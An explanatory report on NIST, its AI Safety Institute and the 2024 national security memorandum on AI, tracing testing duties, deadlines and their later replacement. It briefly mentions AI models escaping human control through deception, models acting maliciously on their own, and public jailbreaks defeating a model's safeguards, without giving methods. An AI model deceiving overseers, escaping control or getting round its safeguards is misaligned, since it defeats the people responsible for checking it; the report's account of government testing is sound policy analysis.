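# Laurie Locascio's NIST and the October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

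## NIST and its AI Safety Institute before the memorandum

President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, a directive on artificial intelligence and national security, on 24 October 2024. Much of it concerns the military and the intelligence agencies, but it also gave a leading role to a civilian office less than a year old, the US AI Safety Institute. The institute became the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing of their most advanced models. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Laurie Locascio directed until she left nine weeks after the signing. President Donald Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026.

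### A laboratory that does not regulate

NIST is a laboratory and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. It began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988. Bloomberg Government, in *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), counted 3,400 employees and about as many guest researchers, students and postdocs. They develop ways to measure things and to check that products meet specifications. Their work ranges from standard weights to the cryptography behind online card payments. NIST cannot license an AI model, fine its developer or order a company to submit to a test. Manufacturers mostly adopt its methods because the methods are useful or because customers and trading partners expect them.

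NIST researchers had worked on forerunners of today's AI for decades, including information retrieval and speech recognition in the 1990s. In January 2023 the agency published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI systems.

Some members of Congress doubted that voluntary guidance would be enough. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, told Locascio at a 2023 hearing that she feared voluntary guardrails would be "too little too late". She accepted that NIST was not a regulator and wanted its expertise to inform Congress's policy debates.

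### Executive Order 14110 and the founding of the institute

*Executive Order 14110*, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, gave NIST new duties. Section 4.1 gave the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through the Director" of NIST, 270 days to produce guidelines for developing safe AI. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to write procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

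Much of this work concerned what the order calls a dual-use foundation model. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and works across many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model that meets these criteria is covered even if it has safeguards.

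One provision, section 4.2, did bind companies. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over industry for national defence. Commerce was to require developers of these models to report their training activities, their protections against theft and the results of their red-team tests. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

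NIST never had that power. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said her office was "not a regulatory organization" in a talk on 31 July 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She said the regulatory authority belonged to the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of Commerce, which had not yet finished the rules (CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024).

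Vice President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Commerce placed it at NIST to carry out the department's share of the order, which does not name a safety institute. On 7 February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed its leaders, as NIST reported in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Kelly came from the White House, where by her own account she had been one of the driving forces behind the order. Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, became chief technology officer. In April Raimondo added five more people, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.

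On paper, Kelly ran an office within Locascio's agency, and Locascio, who was also Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, answered to Raimondo. In practice, Kelly seems to have reported more directly to Raimondo. Raimondo chose the institute's leadership, and Kelly called her "my boss" at the CSIS event, though that phrase may mean little because everyone at NIST ultimately worked for the Commerce Secretary. Most public statements about the institute's plans came from Kelly or Raimondo, and Locascio's were few and general.

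The order also called for the memorandum. Section 4.8 gave the President's national security adviser and a deputy chief of staff 270 days to submit a draft, which was to set out actions for the Defense Department, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and "other relevant agencies". The section does not mention Commerce or NIST, so a reader in 2023 would have had little reason to expect the final memorandum to rely on a standards laboratory.

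### What the institute had by October 2024

Kelly announced testing for national security threats as a priority four months before Biden signed the memorandum. Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), a slide deck of 11 June, includes her presentation on the institute's plans. She proposed a new government capability to test frontier models directly, with an "initial focus on capabilities that could pose a threat to national security". Three months earlier, Nextgov/FCW's *NIST’s new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024) had reported that her emphasis was on AI-generated content and international discussions about standards. The June plan still included both subjects, but now listed testing for security threats separately.

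The U.S. AI Safety Institute published its first substantial guidance on 26 July 2024, the last day of the order's 270-day deadline. This was the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The draft covers only deliberate misuse, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery, and leaves bias, discrimination and false output to other guidelines. It is mainly intended for the companies that first develop a model.

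The draft's seven objectives form a procedure. A developer first lists threat profiles, each combining a type of attacker, a malicious task, and the model capability the task would need. For each profile, it estimates how much the model would add to the tools the attacker already has. Before building a planned model, it forecasts the model's capabilities by comparing it with existing models. The developer then decides what level of risk is unacceptable, protects the model against theft, measures the risk, and releases the model only once the risk is under control. After release, it watches for misuse and publishes information about what it has done.

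The document's weak point is its threshold for unacceptable risk, which the institute left each company to define. The institute also described the document's objectives as aspirational and its practices as suggestions. Its staff acknowledged that the link between a measured capability and real harm is often unclear, that good methods for judging safeguards are lacking, and that knowledge about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded. The last difficulty is a fair argument for government involvement, because federal agencies have expertise that a company cannot easily hire. Kelly made much the same argument at CSIS. She expected to finish the document by the end of the year.

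The institute needed agreements with developers to get access to their models, and on 29 August it announced two, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI set up a framework for giving the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The parties would also research together how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart. A month earlier, Kelly had spoken of commitments from all the leading frontier developers to work on testing. The August announcement covered only two of them, and it mentioned no penalty for withholding a model and no power for the institute to delay a release.

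Congress had cut NIST's budget for fiscal year 2024 by about 10%, according to Lofgren. At a House hearing on 22 May, Locascio said the cuts had led to a hiring freeze and the loss of students and postdocs in other fields. She said NIST was on track to meet its deadlines under the order. But it would be "very, very tough" to go on without more funding for the institute, she said, according to Axios's *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024).

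### Locascio's case for the work

Locascio made her fullest public argument in May 2024, at an exhibition run by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry. NIST published her prepared remarks as *SCSP AI Expo for National Competitiveness*. She began by arguing that "if we don't have trust in a new technology, we won't use it", and that a country that does not use a technology loses its economic benefits. She gave the internet as an example, saying that American online sales passed $1 trillion in 2023 and that people are willing to pay online because NIST's cryptography standards keep their card numbers safe.

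In Locascio's account, trust comes from measurement. When buyers and sellers measure a product in the same way, a manufacturer can compare suppliers and a customer can check what arrives. NIST finds out what to measure by asking companies which measurement problems are holding them back. She described the AI order as a continuation of this work and said the White House had chosen NIST for its record of building trust in new technologies. The AI Safety Institute's job was to build the science for safe AI development, evaluate models and write guidelines.

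In these remarks, Locascio presented national security mainly as something that American leadership in AI would strengthen. She mentioned misuse in passing, but not biological weapons or cyberattacks, two of the dangers that the institute's draft guidance listed that July. Her two statements on the institute's leaders gave just as little detail. In February she expressed confidence that Kelly and Tabassi would develop the "measurement science" needed for safe and trustworthy AI. She used the same phrase in April when she welcomed the new appointees in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

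The comparison with cryptography supports the general point that common standards can help a market grow. It is a weaker guide to testing AI models, because an encryption standard rests on mature mathematics, while the institute's own July draft describes a field without reliable methods. Locascio acknowledged part of this difficulty in *Dr. Laurie E. Locascio* (2024), a November interview with Investment Reports, a content provider for Newsweek. She discussed efforts to reduce bias in AI systems and said that measurements of such traits would never be as precise as purely technical ones.

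In December, Locascio told Bloomberg Government that NIST had worked with companies for decades and had a "pretty seamless relationship" with them. The aim was to help the technology thrive while ensuring people could trust it. By then Trump had won the election and promised to repeal the order, and trade groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others were asking Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent. Their support fits her description, but it may also reflect the institute's lack of power to compel companies to do anything. Locascio did not say what NIST would do if a company refused to cooperate.

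None of these statements is about the memorandum. Locascio came closest on 29 October 2024, five days after the signing, in her slides *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (2024), one of which lists the institute's new tasks without comment. The slides also describe the institute as one of three "pillars" of NIST's AI work, alongside Tabassi's AI Innovation Lab and the use of AI in NIST's own measurement research.

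### A director on her way out

The Senate confirmed Locascio as NIST director in April 2022, after a long career as a NIST scientist and manager and a period as vice president for research at the University of Maryland. On 8 October 2024, sixteen days before Biden signed the memorandum, the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, announced her as its next president and chief executive (*Dr. Laurie E. Locascio Named President and CEO*, 2024). A Commerce spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that she would keep leading NIST's AI work, including the AI Safety Institute, until she left in January (*NIST director to exit in January*, 2024).

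Locascio left on 28 December 2024, 65 days after the memorandum was issued, and Chuck Romine became acting director, according to NIST (2025). The earliest deadlines for the AI Safety Institute's own products came at 180 days, in April 2025, so her successors would have to meet them under a different president.

### What a national security memorandum can do

A national security memorandum is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. Administrations have given such documents various names, and many remain classified for years. Biden's memorandum on AI is public but has a classified annex. The Congressional Research Service report *Executive Orders* (2014) concluded that orders, memoranda and proclamations differ more in form than in substance, since a president may use any of them to direct officials and agencies. According to the service's *Presidential Directives* (2019),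 such a directive stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a later president changes or revokes it.

*Overlooked Orders* (Galvin 2024) reviewed the publicly available directives of this kind and found that presidents have increasingly used them to shape domestic and economic policy. Biden's use of one to assign work to a Commerce Department laboratory fits that pattern.

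Private companies are outside this chain of command. The government generally needs a statute to place a duty on them, as it had in the Defense Production Act for the reporting rules of 2023. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has no such statutory basis for requiring model testing. It is addressed to federal officials, including the Commerce Secretary but not the director of NIST. These officials must carry it out within existing law and with whatever money Congress provides, and no outside party can enforce it in court. The testing is "voluntary" throughout, and the institute's first round was "subject to private sector cooperation", so a developer could decline to hand over a model without violating the memorandum.

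## What the memorandum told Commerce and NIST to do

Nearly all of NIST's part in the memorandum is in section 3.3, on managing the risks of AI. The section made Commerce, acting through the institute, the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers "to facilitate voluntary pre- and post-public deployment testing" of frontier AI models. A year earlier, Executive Order 14110 had assigned NIST's tasks through the agency's director. Section 3.3 names the institute instead of the director, so the work formally went to Kelly's office, although Locascio still ran the agency that housed it.

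The memorandum defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system whose performance is near the cutting edge on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. It sets no threshold of computing power, as the 2023 reporting rules did, so a model can drop out of the category when better ones appear, without becoming any safer. The duties to issue guidance and pass warnings to developers use the order's older term, dual-use foundation model, which depends on how dangerous a model is. If a model was no longer near the cutting edge but could still help someone build a weapon, the institute would no longer have to test it, but would still have to pass on another agency's warning about it.

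### The duties and what would count as doing them

The deadlines below run from 24 October 2024. The last column is an interpretation, because the memorandum contains no test of completion.

| Duty | Deadline | What the institute had to do | What would count as done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | 22 April 2025 (180 days) | "Pursue" voluntary preliminary testing of at least two frontier models, "subject to private sector cooperation" | Real efforts to test two unreleased models, even without a finished test |
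| Guide developers | 22 April 2025 (180 days) | Issue guidance on five topics | Final guidance that covers all five |
| Supply benchmarks | 22 April 2025 (180 days) | Develop or recommend benchmarks or other methods for science, mathematics, code generation and general reasoning | A new or existing method for each of the four subjects |
| Plan classified chemical and biological tests | 22 May 2025 (210 days) | Coordinate with Energy and Homeland Security to develop a roadmap | A roadmap in the hands of the national security adviser |
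| Report to the President | 21 July 2025 (270 days), then at least yearly | Submit at least one report through the national security adviser | Delivery of a report with all three required summaries |
| Lead voluntary unclassified testing | None | Establish an "enduring capability" | Staff, methods and money that outlast any single test |
| Carry risk findings to developers | Whenever an agency makes a serious finding | Act as the government's primary contact with the developer | The developer learns of the finding, and of any recommended fix, from the institute |

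"Pursue" is the weakest verb in these instructions. The institute would have complied even if Kelly's staff had asked every leading developer for an unreleased model and all had refused. It would arguably also have complied if a test had begun by 22 April and ended in May. The target was modest in any case, since the institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The institute had to test whether a model could aid offensive cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the making of other models with those abilities. It could also add other risks to the tests. The two-model duty covers only the period before release, while the institute's general contact role covers the periods before and after. The law firm Covington misread the duty and described these tests as taking place in both periods.

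"Issue guidance" is a firmer instruction. The five topics were:

- how to measure capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons or automated cyberattacks
- how to address societal risks, such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people
- how to develop measures against misuse
- how to test whether safety and security measures work
- how to manage risk from before development through to release.

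The institute's July 2024 draft already dealt with much of this, and the new guidance was supposed to build on the guidelines written under the order. But on a natural reading, another draft would not have met the deadline, because a draft is issued for comment and its advice may change after a developer has followed it. Other agencies' duties also depended on publication. Once the institute published its chemical and biological safety guidance, any agency releasing its own dual-use models trained substantially on chemical or biological data had to adopt it "as appropriate and feasible".

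NIST's own practice offers some support for a looser reading. One of Locascio's slides from 29 October 2024 lists five products that NIST had "successfully delivered" under the executive order, including the July guidance on misuse, which was still a draft. By that standard, NIST could also have counted a second draft as delivered.

The benchmark duty was the easiest to satisfy, because "develop or recommend" allowed the institute to endorse tests that others had written. Its subject was broad, though, and Caleb Withers welcomed the attention to general abilities in *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of line-by-line comments from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The models of the time struggled to work usefully towards a goal over long periods. Withers thought that progress on this weakness could transform several fields at once, including autonomous hacking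 and weapons-related experiments.

The roadmap and the yearly report were both for the White House, and the memorandum did not require anyone to publish them. The institute could have completed both without the public knowing, so the absence of a published report is weak evidence that it failed to do so.

The duty to build an "enduring capability" had no deadline, but it may have been the most ambitious of the seven. Withers contrasted it with the executive order, which he said included many one-time reports and initiatives. A permanent testing office needs money every year, but the memorandum provided none.

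Commerce had deadlines beyond those set for the institute. By 22 April 2025 it had to issue or update its own guidance on managing AI in national security systems, and then review the guidance every year. By 21 July it had to send the President a detailed report on everything it had done under the memorandum and its classified annex, with a plan for further action. It then had to report annually for at least five more years. Commerce also had to support other agencies' work, such as the State Department's strategy for international AI norms and the intelligence director's list of weak points in the AI supply chain. The institute was to help the National Science Foundation bring universities and scientific publishers together on voluntary standards for publishing biological and chemical models that could be misused.

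### Who tests for which danger

The institute was to lead unclassified tests for cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act without human direction. The Department of Energy was to lead both classified and unclassified tests for nuclear risk.

Withers gave two reasons for having classified tests as well as unclassified ones. Specialised data can make a frontier model much more capable at a task, and governments hold much of the data relevant to national security. Unclassified tests also have obvious limits for assessing whether a model could help spread nuclear weapons.

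The memorandum assigned classified testing for cyber threats to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence agency. Its AI Security Center had until 21 February 2025 to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats. The Department of Energy, through its National Nuclear Security Administration, had the same deadline for nuclear and radiological tests. However, the NSA "shall develop" its capability, while Energy "shall seek to develop" one. Energy still had to use that capability to complete evaluations by 22 April, a requirement with no similar hedge.

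The arrangement for chemical and biological threats was the least settled, with no single agency leading the classified tests. Energy, Homeland Security and the institute first had to agree on a roadmap, and Energy then had until 21 July to set up a pilot project with suitable facilities. Homeland Security was to supply threat information and help interpret results. A government that secretly studies how AI could help make biological weapons may look to other countries as though it is developing them, so the roadmap had to propose safeguards against that misunderstanding.

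Any agency that conducted or funded AI safety testing had to share the results with the institute within 30 days of finishing, subject to the rules on classified information. Biden told the State, Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies to use every available authority to hire people with AI skills, including faster security clearances. He did not include Commerce in that instruction, so some of the institute's staff might not have been allowed to read results that the institute had a right to receive.

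The institute also had no part in deciding whether a model was suitable for the government's own use. If the Army wanted a model for planning operations, the Army would have to make that judgment. Agencies could run their own tests before buying a model, even before its public release. A developer might therefore deal with several government testers, with the institute as its main contact.

All of the testing required the developer's consent, except perhaps for models whose weights anyone could download. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held just before the memorandum was published, a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make companies' voluntary commitments more "ironclad". A senior official replied that the administration was still working with Congress on regulation and that the memorandum was mainly about the government's own commitments.

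The institute's unclassified testing also had to address, "as appropriate", risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, including privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. But none of these risks was on the list for the first two models, and no deadline applied to them, so an institute short of staff could have put off testing for them indefinitely without breaking the memorandum's terms. Geoffrey Gertz, another of the CNAS commentators, welcomed the attention to privacy but thought the tests would work better if Congress first passed a comprehensive federal privacy law.

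### A model handed over on 1 March 2025

Suppose, for example, that a company gives an unreleased frontier model to both the institute and the Department of Energy on 1 March 2025.

The institute starts its own tests for cyber, chemical, biological and autonomy risks, and the model counts towards its target of two models. Energy's initial evaluation is due by 31 March, 30 days after its nuclear security staff receive the model at an appropriate classification level. The testers try the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (extra training that might make it more capable).

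On the last day, they conclude that the model could seriously help someone build a radiological weapon. Energy then has another 30 days, until 30 April, to share the result with the institute, leaving out any details that the institute's staff aren't allowed to see.

When any agency determines that a dual-use foundation model could be used to harm public safety significantly, the institute is the main channel for communicating that finding and any recommended fix to the company. The memorandum sets no deadline for passing the finding on to the company. Energy has up to 30 days to report to the institute, though a sensible official would report sooner. If the company releases the model on 15 April, two weeks after Energy learned of the danger, the institute may not have heard yet, and nobody has broken a rule.

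The institute must give developers feedback on its own tests and pass on other agencies' findings of significant danger. But if the Department of Energy found a smaller problem, nobody would have an explicit duty to tell the developer.

The institute's report to the President is due on 21 July. It covers assessments "conducted by or shared with" the institute, so it includes Energy's finding as well as the institute's own results. The institute must also summarise whether it thought fixes were necessary, how well they worked, and whether the testing methods were adequate. Energy must send the President a separate assessment by the same date, with its own recommendation on corrective action. The radiological finding should therefore appear in both documents, neither of which the company has a right to see.

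### "Point of contact" and "port of contact"

The White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), describes a larger role for the institute than the memorandum does. It calls the institute "U.S. industry's primary port of contact in the U.S. Government" without limiting that role to testing. On the press call, an official used a similar phrase, "primary port of call for U.S. AI developers", when describing the memorandum as the institute's charter.

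Under the fact sheet's wording, a company would go to the institute first if it had a question about export controls, wanted to sell software to the Pentagon, or suspected that a foreign government had stolen its model. Section 3.3 doesn't make the institute responsible for any of these. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Biden told the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence to keep up their own contacts with AI companies. The fact sheet itself mentions other agencies giving developers information about cyber and intelligence threats.

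MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI* repeated the broader phrase, and The Record attributed the designation to the memorandum itself. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* tied the contact role to testing and evaluation. That reading is better because the fact sheet was a summary for the public, and only the memorandum gave agencies their orders.

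### What Locascio told NIST's advisers

Locascio showed her October slides to NIST's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. On the slide about the memorandum, she correctly limited the contact role to "testing frontier AI models and communicating risk mitigation measures".

Elsewhere the slide is less precise than the memorandum. It lists "Test at least two frontier models", but the memorandum told the institute only to "pursue" such testing, subject to companies' cooperation. Read literally, the slide commits the institute to more than Biden had required. It also describes the July report as covering the institute's "activities", but that report was supposed to cover findings, fixes and methods, and Commerce was supposed to report on activities. The slide omits the civil rights tests and the 210-day deadline for the roadmap. Locascio presented it as a partial list,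 and these differences probably just come from fitting several pages of instructions onto one slide.

NIST's *Minutes of the Tuesday, October 29, 2024, Hybrid Meeting* (2024) contain one remark by Locascio on the memorandum, in the minute-taker's words. She said that the memorandum and the executive order put the agency "at the forefront" of writing AI safety guidelines and working with companies. The remark includes no opinion on whether the assignment was wise, achievable or properly funded.

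The discussion afterwards came closer to those questions. Topics included how NIST could remain an evaluator without becoming a regulator, and whether it needed a more formal way to coordinate with other agencies, including written agreements. Someone also raised the need to think about AI practice as a discipline while working on "external taskings". The minutes do not identify the speakers, so none of these concerns can be attributed to Locascio. She has made no fuller public comment on the memorandum.

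Every deadline the memorandum set for NIST fell after Locascio had left. In the public text, the only deadlines before the change of president on 20 January 2025 were for two interagency groups, one on buying AI and one on coordinating its use, and neither had to include Commerce. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS pointed out the day after the signing that meeting any later deadline would depend on the next administration.

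## Which duties were carried out, and what replaced them

The clearest evidence that the institute acted on the memorandum comes from the 88 days between the signing and Trump's return to office. Trump left the memorandum in force for another sixteen months, but in June 2025 his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute and gave it his own instructions. These overlapped heavily with Biden's, so it is hard to tell which set the staff followed after that.

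### The duties due in April 2025

The institute carried out the testing duty early. It worked with its British counterpart to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

The two institutes tested Sonnet before Biden signed the memorandum. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, two days before the signing, and the institutes published their results on 19 November. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tried to defeat its safeguards. Sonnet solved 32.5% of the American institute's hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the 35% that the best earlier model in the comparison solved. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, defeated its safeguards in most cases.

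OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, six weeks after the signing, and the institutes published their report on it on 18 December. The report covered the same subjects as before, except safeguards. This time the new model was clearly better at hacking, solving 45% of the challenges against 35% for the best earlier model. It also solved three cryptography problems that no other model in the comparison had solved.

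The verdict is "done", because Biden had told the institute only to "pursue" two tests, and it had working agreements with two developers. A strict reader might count only the o1 test, since the Sonnet test ended before the 180 days began. The bigger gap is that neither public report covered chemical weapons, which were on the memorandum's list.

The institute at least partly carried out the duty to issue guidance. NIST published a second draft of its misuse guidelines, NIST AI 800-1, on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The new draft had appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, which matched the first of the memorandum's five topics. NIST took comments until 15 March, which left its staff a little over five weeks to finish the text by the deadline. By then, Biden's successor had already revoked the order behind the guidelines.

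A second draft falls short of "issue guidance" on the natural reading, although NIST had counted the first draft as delivered.

It is unclear whether the institute completed the benchmark duty, which was to develop or recommend methods. Its 2024 tests used public problem sets, so its staff had chosen methods for at least some of the science and coding on the list. But running a test on two models is a weak form of recommendation, and the tests did not treat mathematics as a separate subject.

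### The roadmap and the yearly report

It is uncertain whether the institute delivered the chemical and biological roadmap or the report to the President, both of which were internal documents. The three agencies that had to write the roadmap joined the same testing taskforce in November 2024, and its subjects included chemical and biological security. This is some circumstantial evidence that they worked on the roadmap, but it doesn't show that they agreed on a plan for classified tests.

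The first yearly report was due on 21 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the institute. If the institute delivered it on time, the next would have been due in July 2026, but Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. The same dates applied to Commerce's report on its own work under the memorandum. Biden had wanted that report every year for at least five more years, but the department never had to produce more than one or two.

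### A taskforce and a permanent testing office

The institute announced its most visible response to the memorandum within four weeks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, released on 20 November 2024, introduced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with the institute as its chair. The founding members came from four departments besides Commerce:

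- Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
- Energy, with ten of its national laboratories
- Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health.

Members were to develop tests together, attack models together and assess risks to national security. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. NIST said the taskforce put into practice the government-wide approach that the memorandum directed. It was also a natural place for agencies to share test results with the institute, as the memorandum required.

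The announcement came two weeks after Trump's election, and Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubts about whether the institute would survive. The institute and the taskforce both survived, and NIST reported that more than ten agencies took part in the taskforce by May 2026. Its growth is hard to judge because the founding list mixes whole departments with offices and laboratories inside them.

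NIST partly built the "enduring capability" for unclassified testing. Its *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released on 5 May 2026, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, so testers could see what a model could do when it didn't refuse. The office has done this testing under two presidents.

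Its money and leadership were less secure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. In April 2026 the White House removed the American office's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

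It is also unclear how well the office passed other agencies' warnings on to developers, since such findings may be secret. Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. This is stronger evidence of weakness in the office's own testing or publicity than of a failure to pass on warnings.

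### Lutnick's instructions

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, the memorandum stayed in force because Biden had issued it as a separate directive. It still gave the institute a national security role, although the order that had led Commerce to create the institute was no longer in effect. Kelly left the institute in February.

In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development* quotes him as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But he kept most of the institute's security work. The center was to be industry's main contact for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new duties included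 assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome.

His list left out system autonomy and civil rights, which the memorandum covered. The center formally still had to deal with them, because a Commerce Secretary cannot cancel a president's directive, but a small office was unlikely to put its staff on subjects its own secretary had dropped.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that the center evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, leading this work with the systems' developers and agencies that had expertise in weapons and cyber threats. It also asked the center to study Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party positions and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. The center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and another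 in May 2026.

On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release. NIST described them as building on earlier partnerships, which the center had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, which went beyond the unclassified work Biden had assigned the institute to lead. The memorandum was still in force that day, but NIST's release does not mention it and credits Lutnick with making the center industry's "primary point of contact".

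Later that month Commerce removed its page about the agreements from its website without explanation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the testing had been cancelled, and two people familiar with the center told Transformer that the testing was continuing.

### The order of 2 June and the memorandum of 5 June

Trump changed the center's position with two documents in one week. The first was Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary scheme for access to the strongest ones. The order requires these agencies to consult Commerce, "through the Director" of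 NIST, but doesn't mention the center.

Under the scheme, a developer would ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking ability exceeds a classified threshold. The director of the NSA would decide. If the model qualifies, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

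The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval, so a company can still decline, as it could under Biden. Biden had put the civilian institute in charge of contact with developers and given the NSA the classified cyber tests, but Trump gave the central decision to the NSA and reduced NIST to an adviser. His scheme covers only cyber capabilities, whereas the institute also had to test for biological and chemical weapons and dangerous autonomy.

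Three days later Trump signed NSPM-11, which deals with the military's and intelligence agencies' own use of AI. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" the memorandum "and associated guidance". This ended every duty Biden had given the institute, whether or not its staff had carried it out.

The scope of "associated guidance" is less clear. The phrase most naturally covers the rules for AI in national security systems that the Biden White House issued alongside the memorandum. It fits NIST AI 800-1 less well, because NIST began that document under the earlier executive order and wrote it for private companies.

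Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials. The Commerce Secretary, who had been among the recipients of Biden's memorandum, is not one of them, and the text names neither NIST nor the center. Two of its provisions do cover nearby ground:

- Section 4(c) told the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. The purpose is to protect advanced AI from theft, including "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The partnerships may include joint attacks on models to find their flaws.
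- Section 5(f) gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence the same deadline to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work.

Neither provision replaces the institute's work, because one protects American models from foreign theft and the other is for checking whether a system is fit for government use. A company could have excellent security and a reliable product and still be about to release a model that helps people make biological weapons. NSPM-11 does not assign any agency to test for that danger before release. It also designates no single contact for developers, and agencies have to coordinate their dealings with industry only "when practicable".

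The White House's stated reasons for the change had little to do with the institute. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, criticised the memorandum for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the armed forces dependent on single suppliers, but did not object to voluntary testing at NIST.

NSPM-11 also did not change Lutnick's instructions. It preserves the legal authority of agencies and their heads, and Lutnick had used his own authority a year earlier to make the center the point of contact for industry. The center could therefore formally keep that role after losing its presidential mandate.

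### Whom developers deal with now

Within days, administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the new order into effect, The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story. The center was expected to keep testing internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that the center was already doing.

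Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let the center work alongside the agency and publish the center's research where possible.

The pause was partial. In July the British institute and the center published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, cited that assessment in August. He also complained that the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, work the Action Plan had specifically called for.

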